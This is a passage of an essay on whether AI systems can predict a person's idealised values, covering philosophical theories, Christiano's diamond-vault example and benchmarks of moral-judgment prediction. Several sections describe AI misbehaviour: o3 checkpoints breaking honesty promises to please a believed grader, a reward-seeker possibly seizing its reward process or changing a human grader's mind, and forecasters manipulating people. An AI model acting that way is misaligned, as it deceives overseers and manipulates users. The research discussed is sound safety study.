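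We can run this test without asking Mara if we use a predictor that covers hypothetical situations. We describe a situation in which she has read and accepted the research on tar, and the predictor gives what she would say. This suggests a general fix for the problem of error. Instead of predicting what Mara will endorse, we could predict her *idealised endorsement*, meaning what she would endorse under better conditions, such as full information or longer reflection.

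### Lewis's definition of value

Some philosophers think that idealised endorsement makes things valuable, and isn't only a way of catching mistakes. The best-known theory of this kind is by Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989. He held that something is a value just when we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. He noted that this is only a schema until we say what valuing is, what sort of thing can be a value, which conditions are ideal, who "we" are, and how strong the connection is between being a value and being something we would value.

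Lewis held that something is a value if we would value it under ideal conditions. He thought that valuing something means wanting to want it, so an addict who wants his drug but hates himself for wanting it doesn't value it. The conditions are ideal when a person imagines the thing as fully and vividly as possible. Lewis left open who "we" are. He thought that people who call something a value make several claims at once, and then see which ones they can defend. The strongest is that everyone would value it, and the weakest is that the speaker would.

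On this theory, the doctor and the friend disagree about whether Mara would want to go on wanting cigarettes if she vividly imagined life with and without them. She would if she likes smoking, but not if she has a craving. Mara could also be wrong about her values, because what she endorses today may differ from what she would endorse under ideal conditions. Lewis said his theory comes "too close for comfort" to implying that different things would have been values if people had been differently disposed.

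Lewis's ideal conditions play the same role as Warren's normal situations, so we can ask whether anyone can describe them without assuming what is valuable. Lewis's description is psychological, and an observer can judge how vividly Mara is imagining something without first knowing what is valuable. The disadvantage is that a person could imagine something cruel very vividly and still want to want it.

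Smith (1989) took the other approach at the same symposium. He proposed that an act is right if a person would want to do it after deliberating by valid principles of reason. One such principle is that if an end is desirable, so are the means to it, other things being equal. Hardly anyone disputes this principle, and it is all we need to correct Mara about light cigarettes. But Smith's candidates also included a principle of limited altruism, which says that relieving someone's pain if you can is desirable, other things being equal. We would need something like this second principle to decide whether Mara should give weight to her sister's distress about her smoking.

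A predictor could forecast what Mara would want if she reasoned by any principle we gave it, but its forecasts wouldn't show which principles are valid. Smith accepted that there may be no valid altruistic principles. He thought judgments about what is right would then all be false, strictly speaking, though we might decide to use "right" to mean something less ambitious.

### Full information

Other philosophers define a person's good by what she would want if she knew everything relevant. In Peter Railton's 1986 version, we imagine a Mara who is fully informed and reasons without error, and ask what she would want the actual Mara to want. The informed Mara acts as an adviser, so she may want the actual Mara to use nicotine patches even though she doesn't need them herself.

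David Sobel objected in 1994 that no single adviser could have all the information. To compare the lives open to Mara, the adviser would have to know what each is like from the inside, and some of those experiences depend on ignorance. Someone who grows up in a closed religious community, unaware that people live differently, has an experience that nobody can have while remembering a hundred other lives. The adviser could perhaps live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all her memories at the end. Sobel doubted that she could then compare the lives reliably. Recovering so many memories at once would be a strange and overwhelming experience, which might affect how she saw all of them.

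Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that even if such an adviser were possible, it is unclear why Mara should listen to her. How a fact affects someone depends on her temperament and abilities, so we would have to change Mara a great deal before she could appreciate every fact that bears on her life. After living through lung cancer and several thousand careers, the adviser might see the evening cigarette as something she has outgrown. Mara could reasonably object that the adviser's preferences, however well informed, are somebody else's.

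These objections are strong against *full* information but much weaker against telling Mara about the tar, because one leaflet won't turn her into a different person. However, the leaflet doesn't settle whether she has a craving or simply likes smoking, and we turned to idealisation partly to answer that question.

### Extrapolating everyone

Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what the MIRI researchers meant by "human values" in their dispute with Barnett, applies the same idea to humanity. In 2004 Yudkowsky described it as what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be, and had developed further together. A machine would act only where these extrapolated wishes agreed.

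He also suggested ways to judge how far such a machine could rely on its results. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain to the actual person what her extrapolated self wants. *Spread* is how uncertain the result is, and *muddle* is how much it contradicts itself. In the case of Mara's light cigarettes the distance is short, because a paragraph about tar would be enough to explain it to her. If extrapolated Mara wanted something that actual Mara could not understand after a year of explanation, Rosati's objection would apply fully.

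Even after idealisation, people may want different things. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, treats this disagreement as a recurring problem for theories like Lewis's. Lewis could limit his claim to fewer people. Yudkowsky's machine would not act where people disagree, which is safer than imposing one group's wishes on the rest, but nobody knows how much humanity would agree on.

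The description also leaves open how much more people should know, how long they should grow up together, and which of their wishes about their own characters should count. These questions have to be settled before any extrapolation can start. Yudkowsky wanted to settle them using people's own wishes about extrapolation. But Mara's present wishes may rest on mistakes too, and to use her extrapolated wishes, we would already need to know how to extrapolate them.

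### Why the better conditions should matter

People usually idealise to get a more accurate measurement. For example, we might check a watch's battery because a flat one can make the watch show the wrong time. Enoch (2005) points out in *Why idealize?* that this reason applies only if the correct time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the correct time, a slow watch would be as good as any other, and nobody would have a reason to change the battery.

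Enoch's point is a problem for anyone who thinks that Mara's endorsement makes quitting valuable. They have to explain why her informed endorsement should count for more than the one she gives at the shop. If they answer that an informed person is more likely to be right about what is valuable, they imply that something other than her endorsement determines what is valuable, and that her endorsement is only a way of finding it out.

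Sobel defended idealisation against Enoch, despite his own doubts about full information. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may have no desire to eat it and yet love it on the first bite. Her present indifference is not really a reaction to the taste, because she doesn't know the taste. We can therefore prefer her informed reaction without supposing that pineapple is good independently of what anyone likes. Replying to Sobel in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, Enoch again pointed out that philosophers who base value on people's responses rarely count all of people's actual responses, and privilege some of them.

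A different defence compares values with colours. A ripe tomato looks brownish under an orange street lamp, but we call it red because we go by how it looks in daylight. We would do this even if being red were just a disposition to look red to us. So a property can depend on our responses, but on some of them more than others. This seems right, but nearly everyone agrees to judge colours by daylight, and it's hard to say which conditions we should go by for Mara's decision about smoking.

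Sobel's answer works best when a person has misunderstood what she is getting, as Mara has with light cigarettes. But Mara has smoked every evening for years and knows what a cigarette is like, so better acquaintance with smoking probably won't show whether the pleasure is worth the risk to her.

### Two arguments in two orders

Suppose we want to know what Mara would endorse after hearing two good arguments about smoking:

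- **The argument from withdrawal.** Nicotine withdrawal makes a cigarette seem better than it is, so how she feels at seven in the evening is poor evidence of what matters to her.
- **The argument from fear.** Fear of illness makes people overlook everything else when they plan their lives, so what she resolves at breakfast is poor evidence of what matters to her.

Each argument is reasonable, and each discredits the evidence for the other. If Mara accepts the argument from withdrawal first, she will suspect that the argument from fear appeals to her only because she wants a cigarette, and if she accepts the argument from fear first, she will suspect that the other appeals to her only because she is frightened.

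Suppose Mara's score is positive when she favours quitting and negative when she favours smoking, and that she starts at 0. An argument moves her 2 points if she hears it with an open mind, but only 0.5 if she has already accepted the opposing argument.

| Order | After the first argument | After the second argument | She endorses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal, then fear | 2 | 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 | Quitting |
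| Fear, then withdrawal | −2 | −2 + 0.5 = −1.5 | Smoking |

Mara hears the same two arguments in either order, learns the same facts and makes no mistake in logic. The predictor can forecast perfectly what she would endorse after each order. But there is no single answer to what she would endorse after hearing both arguments, because her answer depends on the order. Whoever chooses the order therefore partly determines what she will turn out to value.

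Giving Mara more time may not help. If she hears both arguments ten times in the same order and keeps discounting the second, her score will be 15 with one order and −15 with the other. She might notice that she is doing this and reweigh the arguments, but then she would need to decide how far each discredits the other. Averaging the scores from the two orders gives 0, which is not a verdict. We could also ask her which order is fairer, but her answer may depend on which argument she has heard.

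A more cautious rule would accept only what Mara would endorse in *every* reasonable order of hearing the facts and arguments. This gives the right result for light cigarettes, because she will change her mind about them whenever she learns about the tar. It gives no result on whether she should quit. If her answer really depends on which of the two arguments she hears first, that may be correct, since she may never have settled the matter.

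### What to check the forecast against

We can check a forecast of what Mara will say tomorrow by waiting until then, but waiting won't let us check a forecast of what she would say with full information, because she will never have it.

We can check predictions about smaller steps. Researchers could have a system predict how Mara's judgment will change when she learns one fact, tell her the fact, and ask her again a week later. They could do the same with thousands of people, with several facts, or with discussions that last for months. They could also vary the order of the arguments to see whether people still endorse the same things. A system that passed all these tests would deserve some trust in its predictions about people who were modestly better informed, but the tests wouldn't show that it was right about a Mara who knew everything.

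Philosophers have had a similar argument about very large numbers. Most sums are too long for anyone to do, so it is unclear what makes it true that Jones means addition by "plus" in those cases too. Simon Blackburn compared her to a glass, which we say would break if struck on Alpha Centauri, although no ordinary glass would survive the journey. Perhaps Jones would similarly give the right answer to a very long sum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Paul Boghossian's reply that the glass on Alpha Centauri would be the same as the glass on earth, while Jones might need a brain the size of the universe. With such a brain she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but this doesn't show that she has the potential to be world champion.

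The same reply applies to a fully informed Mara. If she has to become a very different kind of being before she can answer, her answer is weak evidence about any disposition she has now. Rosati's objection and the difficulty of checking the forecast both come from how much she would have to change.

The researchers might grade the forecasts by how plausible they seem. This is practical, and they may have nothing better for the remote cases. But the system would then learn to produce forecasts that the researchers find plausible, whether or not Mara would agree with those forecasts under any conditions.

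### Approval and the thing approved

Christiano described a case in which this happens even with perfect data. In his "easy goal inference problem", an algorithm with unlimited computing power is given everything a person would do in any situation and has to find a reasonable account of what she wants. The problem is "easy" only because it leaves out the difficulty of collecting data. If the algorithm looks for the account that best fits the person's behaviour, it will model her mistakes without identifying them as mistakes.

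In 2021, Christiano and two colleagues described a similar difficulty with getting a system to report what it knows. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and people watch the vault through a camera. They train the system to answer questions by rewarding the answers they believe are correct. When they ask whether the diamond is safe, the system could report what it has worked out about the diamond, or it could predict what the people will believe after looking at the camera and report that. The two answers are the same as long as the people are right. If a thief steals the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the lens, the truthful answer is no, but the people will reward yes.

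The same question applies to Mara's values. Suppose doctors train a system by rewarding its answers about what would be best for their patients. It may learn to report what is best for Mara, or what her doctors would believe is best for her. These answers are the same whenever the doctors judge correctly, so those cases can't show which one the system has learned. The comparison with the diamond is imperfect, because there is a fact about whether the diamond is in the vault, but there may be none about whether Mara has a craving. But she is certainly wrong about light cigarettes, and a doctor who shared her mistake would reward the wrong answer.

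#### An experiment on graders

In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a language model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn to do what its developers want, or to do what it believes the grader rewards. These two kinds of model behave identically when the grader rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), at Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to tell some of them apart.

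The researchers separated them by changing what the models believed. They made two copies of the same model and trained each on a different large set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. They used training rather than instructions because the model might not have believed the instructions, or might have recognised a test and acted accordingly. Then they gave both copies a coding task that the copies could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

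They did this with two versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

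The late version mostly did whatever it believed the grader rewarded, even against the wishes of the company's leadership, and its written reasoning often made this choice explicit. Højmark and colleagues found the same tendency across 14 coding evaluations, in which the documents concerned harmless preferences, such as the style of quotation mark. The models followed the grader's preference more as training went on, though the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. When the documents described conflicting preferences between two other parties, such as users and developers, the models' behaviour changed comparatively little during training. Training a separate model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

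The o3 versions had no safety training, so these results don't show how OpenAI's released models behave. But they show that good behaviour can depend on a belief about what someone will reward, and that observers can find this out by changing the belief. Mara's sister could use the same idea. If Mara stopped talking about quitting once she believed her friends no longer cared whether she smoked, she had probably been saying it for their approval.

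A system that aims for approval may do well as long as its judges are well informed. Højmark and colleagues expect problems when there is no grader, and when the grader is flawed, because the system will then pursue what looks correct over what is correct. They add that an extreme reward-seeker might try to take over the process that assigns its rewards. If the grader is a person, the system could do this by changing that person's mind.

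### Forecasts that come true because someone made them

So far the predictor has only watched Mara. If it can also influence her, it can become more accurate by making her easier to predict.

If Mara meets the two arguments about smoking in a random order, she endorses quitting half the time, and a forecaster who doesn't know the order will be right only half the time. A system that chooses the order can be right every time. It can always show her the argument from withdrawal first and forecast that she will endorse quitting, or always show her the argument from fear first and forecast that she will endorse smoking. Training that rewards accuracy would favour a system that controls the order, but it wouldn't favour either order over the other.

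The system may not even need to choose what Mara reads, because its forecasts can themselves change what she does. Suppose she asks whether she will still be smoking in the spring. If the answer is yes, she will get discouraged and keep smoking, but if it is no, she will be encouraged and quit. Either forecast comes true if the system makes it, so a perfect record can't show that it gave her the right one. No forecast will be correct for a contrary person who hears it, because she quits to prove a pessimist wrong and relapses once someone expects her to succeed.

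Developers could score only the forecasts that people never see, which would remove the reward for announcing a forecast to make it come true. But a system that books Mara's appointments or chooses her news influences her judgments in other ways, and that influence can still make a secret forecast come true. A system that learns from her approval raises the same problem, because it can score well either by giving her things she already approves of or by changing what she approves of.

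Influence isn't always bad. The leaflet about tar changes Mara's judgment, and so does a friend who talks her through a difficult decision. To separate help from manipulation, we need a view about which changes she would welcome and why. Predicting that she will be pleased afterwards isn't enough, since successful manipulation might please her too.

### Instructions and what people value

AI companies have begun to write rules for cases where people's instructions are not a full guide to their values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) announces a new version of the company's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI wants the models to understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions, so that they can use good judgment when the instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI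 Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes the company as describing this faithfulness to human intent as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them." The models should still follow instructions, within limits that OpenAI and the developers of each application set.

OpenAI's Model Spec, as quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, warns against a model that follows instructions only literally or optimises for immediate approval, and also against one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model should consider how a person might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think. For example, someone who asks it to send an angry email might regret it later, so the model can raise this before sending it. But it should not treat its prediction of what the person will eventually decide as a decision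 they have already made.

This use of idealised endorsement avoids some of the difficulties with the theories. The model uses the forecast to choose what to bring to Mara's attention, then acts on her decision. Nobody has to show that a fully informed Mara is possible, or that the actual Mara should obey her. Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, thinks many of the document's new examples give little guidance on hard cases because their answers are obvious for several reasons. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully behave as the document describes.

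At the shop, a system that followed this guidance could tell Mara about the tar and remind her of what she said at breakfast. It would not cancel her cigarette order merely because it expected her to be grateful in the spring. It would still have to choose which considerations to raise and which to put first. With the arguments from withdrawal and fear, that choice could determine whether she buys the pack.

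## What tests of AI systems show

A system that chooses which considerations to raise with Mara has to predict how she will respond to them. Researchers have tested how well AI systems predict moral judgments, but mostly for people's average answers and rarely for the answers of one particular person. The results look much more impressive on some measures than on others.

### What an accuracy score measures

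Suppose people rate four acts on a scale from −4 (extremely wrong) to 4 (extremely right), and a language model rates the same acts:

| | Act 1 | Act 2 | Act 3 | Act 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's average rating | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Model's rating | −4 | −2 | 2 | 4 |

Researchers usually report the correlation between the two rows, *r*. For each act, let *h* be how far people's rating lies above or below their average over all the acts, and let *m* be the same for the model. Then

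*r* = Σ*hm* / √(Σ*h*² × Σ*m*²)

Both rows average 0, so *h* and *m* are the ratings themselves, and *r* = 20 / √(10 × 40) = 1. The model gets a perfect score even though it is wrong about every act, by 1.5 points on average. Correlation stays the same when a model stretches the scale or shifts every rating by the same amount. A model that added 3 points to each human rating would also score 1, although it would approve of all four acts.

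### Matching the average person

In 2023, Danica Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios with people's ratings and found a correlation of 0.95. The scenarios came from earlier psychology studies and ranged from yelling at a waiter to seriously harming someone. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with four models on 30 of these scenarios and found correlations between 0.97 and 0.99.

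Those 30 scenarios were easy, though, because people's average ratings were all about 2 to 3.5 points above or below neutral. A program that rated every good act 3 and every bad act −3 would correlate with those averages at about 0.99, matching the best of the four models. So the high correlations on this set show little more than that the models could tell clearly good acts from clearly bad ones.

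Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes how Matthew Grizzard's team measured the size of the errors in predictions from two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o, by comparing them with average ratings of 60 situations from 940 people. The predictions correlated highly with the averages but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse, much like the model in the table above.

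One model used only nine different scores for the 60 situations and the other used 16, while the human averages took 57 different values. Part of this difference probably comes from averaging, since the mean of hundreds of ratings can take almost any value even if each person picks a whole number.

Newer models do better. In *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected ratings of 144 scenarios from 727 people chosen to represent the US population. Half of the scenarios were new, so they are unlikely to have been in the models' training data. Correlations between the models' ratings and people's ranged from 0.93 for GPT-3.5 to 0.97 for GPT-5. But Qwen-3-32B, a much smaller open model, had the smallest errors. Its mean squared error was 0.57, compared with 1.00 for GPT-5, or typical errors of about 0.75 points and 1 point on a scale from −4 to 4.

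For comparison, the researchers randomly split their human raters into two halves, whose average ratings differed by 0.23 points per scenario. The difference was statistically significant every time they repeated the split. So a statistically significant gap between a model and people doesn't by itself mean that the model has misjudged anything, and the size of the gap matters more.

The models did much worse outside these short American scenarios. Dillion and colleagues also asked GPT-4.1 to predict average answers to 36 survey questions about family and gender roles in 32 countries, and the correlation fell to 0.60. Its errors were smallest in the United States and largest in Japan.

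A model that passed all these tests could predict what an average person would say about a briefly described act. That would be valuable for a use like the one Barnett had in mind, where ordinary human accuracy is good enough. But these tests can't show whether the model can tell people's mistakes from their values, because they count people's answers as correct. If most raters wrongly thought that light cigarettes are safer, a model that agreed with them would score higher than one that didn't.

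### Predicting one person

Mara's sister wants to know about Mara, and an average over 727 Americans may be a poor guide to Mara. Dillion and colleagues tested individual prediction by giving Meta's Llama-3.3-70B model seven facts about each of 16,000 survey respondents: sex, age, country, education, employment, religion, and whether they lived in an urban or rural area. The model then answered the 36 family questions as that person. Its answers correlated with the real ones at only 0.28, so they accounted for about 8% of the variation.

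This test is hard because nobody could say much about Mara's view of smoking from her age and religion. A friend relies on what Mara has said and done before, but earlier choices may not be enough either. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) gave language models a few of a person's previous decisions about transplant patients, and the models still failed to infer that person's preferences.

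### Disagreement

A model can also predict a group's average rating exactly without matching anyone's view. If half of a group rates an act −3 and the other half rates it 3, a prediction of 0 matches the mean but doesn't capture the disagreement.

Researchers have often tested whether a model captures such disagreement by asking it the same question hundreds of times and treating the answers as if they came from hundreds of people. The answers usually vary much less than people's do. Dillion and colleagues instead asked models directly to estimate what share of people would choose each rating, or the average and spread of the ratings. These estimates were mostly much closer to the real distribution, although the best way of asking differed from model to model.

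It makes sense that this works better. Mara's doctor would say smoking is a bad idea all 500 times he was asked, but he could still estimate how many of his patients disagree.

GPT-5's confidence in its ratings also gave some indication of how much people disagreed. It tended to report less confidence when human ratings of a scenario were more spread out (a correlation of −0.44). But its confidence was almost uncorrelated with how far its rating was from the human average (−0.02), so high confidence did not indicate that the rating was close to people's.

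*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) compared the verdicts of ten models with 51,776 human verdicts on 1,618 real dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. One person could afford to help pay for a brother's graduate school but had two children to think of. The researchers first had GPT-4o-mini retell the posts so that models would be less likely to recognise them. The models did well when people nearly all agreed. When people were almost evenly split, GPT models were off by about 34 percentage points on average on the share who approved.

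Russo and colleagues asked each model repeatedly, which probably makes the models look worse than asking for the shares directly would. But the researchers also compared the reasons that people and models gave, after sorting them into 60 values such as honesty and care. The ten values that models mentioned most made up 81.6% of their mentions, while people's top ten made up 35.2% of theirs. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

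Comparing the reasons that people and models give is more informative about understanding than comparing their verdicts. A model that always appeals to autonomy may reach the popular verdict about the brother's tuition but miss what most people thought was at stake. Still, the reason a person or a model states may not be what produced the verdict, so a model that matched people's stated reasons perfectly might only have learned how people justify their verdicts. The narrow range of values that models cite also depends partly on prompting. When Russo and colleagues told the models which values people tend to raise on a given topic, the match with people's verdicts improved by 64.3%.

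### Indecision about a kidney

People sometimes refuse to choose. In earlier experiments, people decided which of two patients should receive a single kidney. Dickerson and colleagues took data from those experiments and gave the same choices to language models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, three Gemini models up to 2.5 Pro, two DeepSeek models, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3.

One set of 14 choices about who should get a kidney described the patients by age, drinking habits and number of dependents. People chose the less popular patient about 17% of the time. The researchers gave each model the same choices 60 times, and the corresponding share was between 0.2% and 6%. They then added the option of flipping a coin. People used it fairly evenly across the scenarios, but most models almost never used it. Replacing the coin flip with "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made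 little difference.

The models also combined considerations more rigidly than people did. In another experiment, 289 people mostly put age before drinking habits, but might still prefer an older patient to a young one who drank heavily and had a history of cancer. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker.

These results show what the models chose, which may differ from what they would have predicted people would choose. A doctor who never flips coins could still know that a third of his colleagues would, and the researchers didn't ask the models how many people would flip one. So the results are good evidence against replacing a panel of people with these models, but weaker evidence that the models didn't know how undecided people are.

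A further experiment did test prediction, using 40 choices from each of 132 people. The researchers trained four smaller models on everyone's first 30 choices and tested them on the last ten. The best model, Qwen-3-14B, improved from 58% correct to 77%, where guessing would give about 50%. Training on data with the coin option taught the models to flip coins, but most of their flips came where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than three-quarters of the cases in which the person had flipped.

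The researchers also trained a decision tree, a simple program that asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the patients' ages, drinking and dependents. It got 78% right, slightly more than the best language model. Nobody would say that the decision tree understands why it matters that a patient has children, so a similar score is no reason to think the language model does.

It is also unclear whether a system should reproduce people's coin flips. *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026) quotes the study's leader, Hadi Hosseini, as suggesting that people express indecision "perhaps because they don't want to accept agency". Someone might flip a coin because the patients' claims seem equally strong, which is a value judgment about fairness, or to avoid feeling responsible, which she might on reflection regard as a lack of courage. A model that predicted every flip correctly would pass the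 test even if it could not distinguish these reasons.

### Changing a word

To find out whether a model responds to the meaning of a scenario or only to its wording, we can change a few words so that the meaning changes a lot. Schröder and colleagues did this with their 30 scenarios. They asked 374 people to rate either the original or the reworded versions, and gave both versions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 and CENTAUR, a version of Llama 3.1 that other researchers had trained on about ten million human answers from psychology experiments. Here are four of the changes:

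| What the person did | Changed to | People's average rating | GPT-4o-mini's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off an elder's beard to *shame* him | to *shave* him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Found a briefcase and looked for its *owner* | its *key* | 3.36 → −0.47 | 3.64 → 3.74 |
| Campaigned to free *wrongfully* convicted prisoners | *rightfully* convicted | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Set traps to kill stray *cats* | *rats* | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

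Across all 30 scenarios, people's ratings moved by an average of 2.20 points, compared with 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 1.18 for Llama and 1.25 for CENTAUR. On the reworded scenarios, the correlation between people's and models' ratings fell to between 0.46 and 0.64. CENTAUR did no better than Llama, so training on millions of human answers doesn't seem to have helped here.

Dillion and colleagues replied that many of the reworded scenarios were too odd to be a fair test. One described a person who "rescued a tree from an injured kitten". People rated the reworded scenarios the most confusing and also disagreed most about them. Across the four models Dillion and colleagues tested, including GPT-5, errors were 1.08 points larger on the reworded scenarios than on the originals. After they adjusted for confusion and disagreement, the difference fell to 0.44 points and was no longer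 statistically significant.

They also wrote 72 versions of their own that changed the meaning but stayed coherent. The models' ratings of these correlated with people's at 0.89 to 0.95, and the models' errors were not reliably larger than on the originals.

The reply explains a good part of the result but perhaps not all of it. With only 30 pairs of scenarios, the adjusted difference could plausibly be anything from slightly below zero to more than a point. Dillion and colleagues acknowledge that the adjustment may also remove some of what we want to measure, because scenarios that divide people may be harder to judge. A campaign to free rightfully convicted prisoners is not confusing, so GPT-4o-mini seems to have missed the point of that sentence. But the 72 coherent rewordings suggest that such failures are not typical, even for GPT-4o-mini, which was one of the models tested on both sets.

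Passing a test like this would show that a model is also accurate on sentences it has not seen before. It would also be some evidence that the model grasps reasons, because each rewording removes or reverses the reason for the original judgment. Hills's list of abilities includes drawing the right conclusion from a changed reason, and a model that rates looking for the briefcase's owner as acceptable, but not looking for its key, has done something similar. Passing would show little about whether people's judgments are mistaken, because the test again treats people's ratings as the correct answers.

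### Values that nobody has expressed

Future AI systems may have to deal with cases much less familiar than ones in which a few words have been changed. They may bring about outcomes that nobody has ever judged, and would have to work out what people think of them. de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls this the value generalization problem. People care about far more than they ever have a chance to show. De Font-Reaulx would hate to find a scorpion in his bedroom, for instance, but he has never had to run away from one, so a system that watched him all his life would have no direct evidence of that dislike.

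This problem is different from the problem that the same behaviour can fit different values. Even if a system had correctly interpreted everything Mara has done and said, it would still have to extend those interpretations to new cases.

De Font-Reaulx thinks this is possible because people value many things as means to others. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom either, because it would threaten things that nearly everyone cares about. His formula for the value of an outcome *o* is

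*V*(*o*) = *r*(*o*) + Σ *Impact*(*o*, *x*)

Here *r*(*o*) is how much the person values *o* for its own sake. *Impact*(*o*, *x*) is the difference *o* makes to the expected value of some further outcome *x*, according to the person's own beliefs.

Suppose Miriam values having flu at −10 and not having it at 0. She thinks a vaccination would cut her risk from 20% to 5%, and she doesn't care about being vaccinated for its own sake. The vaccination is worth (−10 × 0.05) − (−10 × 0.20) = 1.5 to her. A system that recorded only the 1.5 could predict that she will get vaccinated. A system that also recorded how the 1.5 was calculated could predict that she won't bother if she learns she is already immune.

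We could test whether a system has learned where Mara's values come from by training it on her judgments about ordinary cigarettes, then asking it whether she would still want to quit if someone invented a harmless one. If it consistently passed such tests, it would be predicting her judgments accurately without precedents to copy, which would be hard to explain unless it had learned something about her reasons.

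De Font-Reaulx doubts that statistical methods can predict human value judgments about outcomes that have never occurred, since there are no earlier instances to generalise from. Results on newly written scenarios suggest he may be too pessimistic about language models, though those scenarios mostly described familiar kinds of help and harm.

De Font-Reaulx's method doesn't include a way to find the first values. If we start with a mirror image of Mara who wants to ruin her health, every value we derive will have the wrong sign, even though the values will all be consistent with one another. He also leaves open what a system should do for someone who values smoking only because she wrongly believes it is harmless. The formula uses her beliefs, true or false, so it gives what she values now.

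### Predicting orbits without gravity

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler predicted the positions of the planets very accurately by fitting their paths to ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applied to many other things. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a neural network that learned to predict orbits would also learn Newton's law.

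Researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' next positions. They then trained it a little further on some examples of the gravitational force on a planet and had it predict other forces. If it had been using something like Newton's law to predict positions, a few examples should have been enough for it to predict the forces too.

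The network predicted the forces poorly. The researchers then gave its predictions for five samples of solar systems to a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses and *r* is the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each sample, and none was Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't include distance. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure found the correct law every time.

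Vafa and colleagues found something similar with Othello, the board game in the experiment that Chalmers describes. They trained several kinds of network to predict moves, and then trained them further to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards often contained errors but still allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real ones. The networks seemed to have tracked only as much of the board as they needed to predict the next move.

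*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to particular design choices, so the failure does not show that a system trained to predict value judgments will miss the values behind them. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and their network had to learn from scratch which bins were next to each other. It never learned this well, and without accurate distances it could hardly find a law that depends on distance. Liu and colleagues gave their network continuous coordinates and added noise to the training data so that small errors would not build up. It then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. When they also restricted it to the planet's most recent positions, so that it could not fit a curve to the whole path, it came to represent Newtonian forces.

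So a system trained on prediction can learn an underlying law, but it isn't guaranteed to. This is at least a warning about Mara's case. A system could predict thousands of her remarks from patterns in the remarks themselves, without representing anything like a fear for her health. To check for this, we could adapt the test Vafa and colleagues used. We would give the system a few examples of a new kind of question, such as whose advice Mara would take, and see whether its other answers made sense given her reasons. If they did, that would be evidence that the system grasped those reasons.

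The two cases differ in other ways. Vafa and colleagues knew Newton's law and could check the network's formulas against it, but nobody has the correct formula for Mara. Ellipses also give wrong predictions in some circumstances, such as when a second star passes close to the planet, so a network that predicted every possible solar system perfectly could not rely on them alone. Testing more predictions can therefore expose a system that has learned the wrong physics, but it cannot expose the mirror image of Mara, because all of its predictions are correct.

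### Tests of moral competence

Some people think the best models are good at moral reasoning. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* calls them "probably more adept at moral reasoning than the median human" and suggests that doubters try a moral problem on a very capable model. In a 2025 experiment that Schröder and colleagues describe, people rated GPT-4o's moral reasoning as slightly more moral, trustworthy and correct than an expert ethicist's.

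Such ratings show that people like the answers, but this is weak evidence of moral competence, as Haas, Bridgers and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities explain in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026). Models' training data probably includes most published moral dilemmas and the commentary on them, so a good answer may imitate someone else's reasoning. The roadmap proposes tests that a model should fail if it is only imitating.

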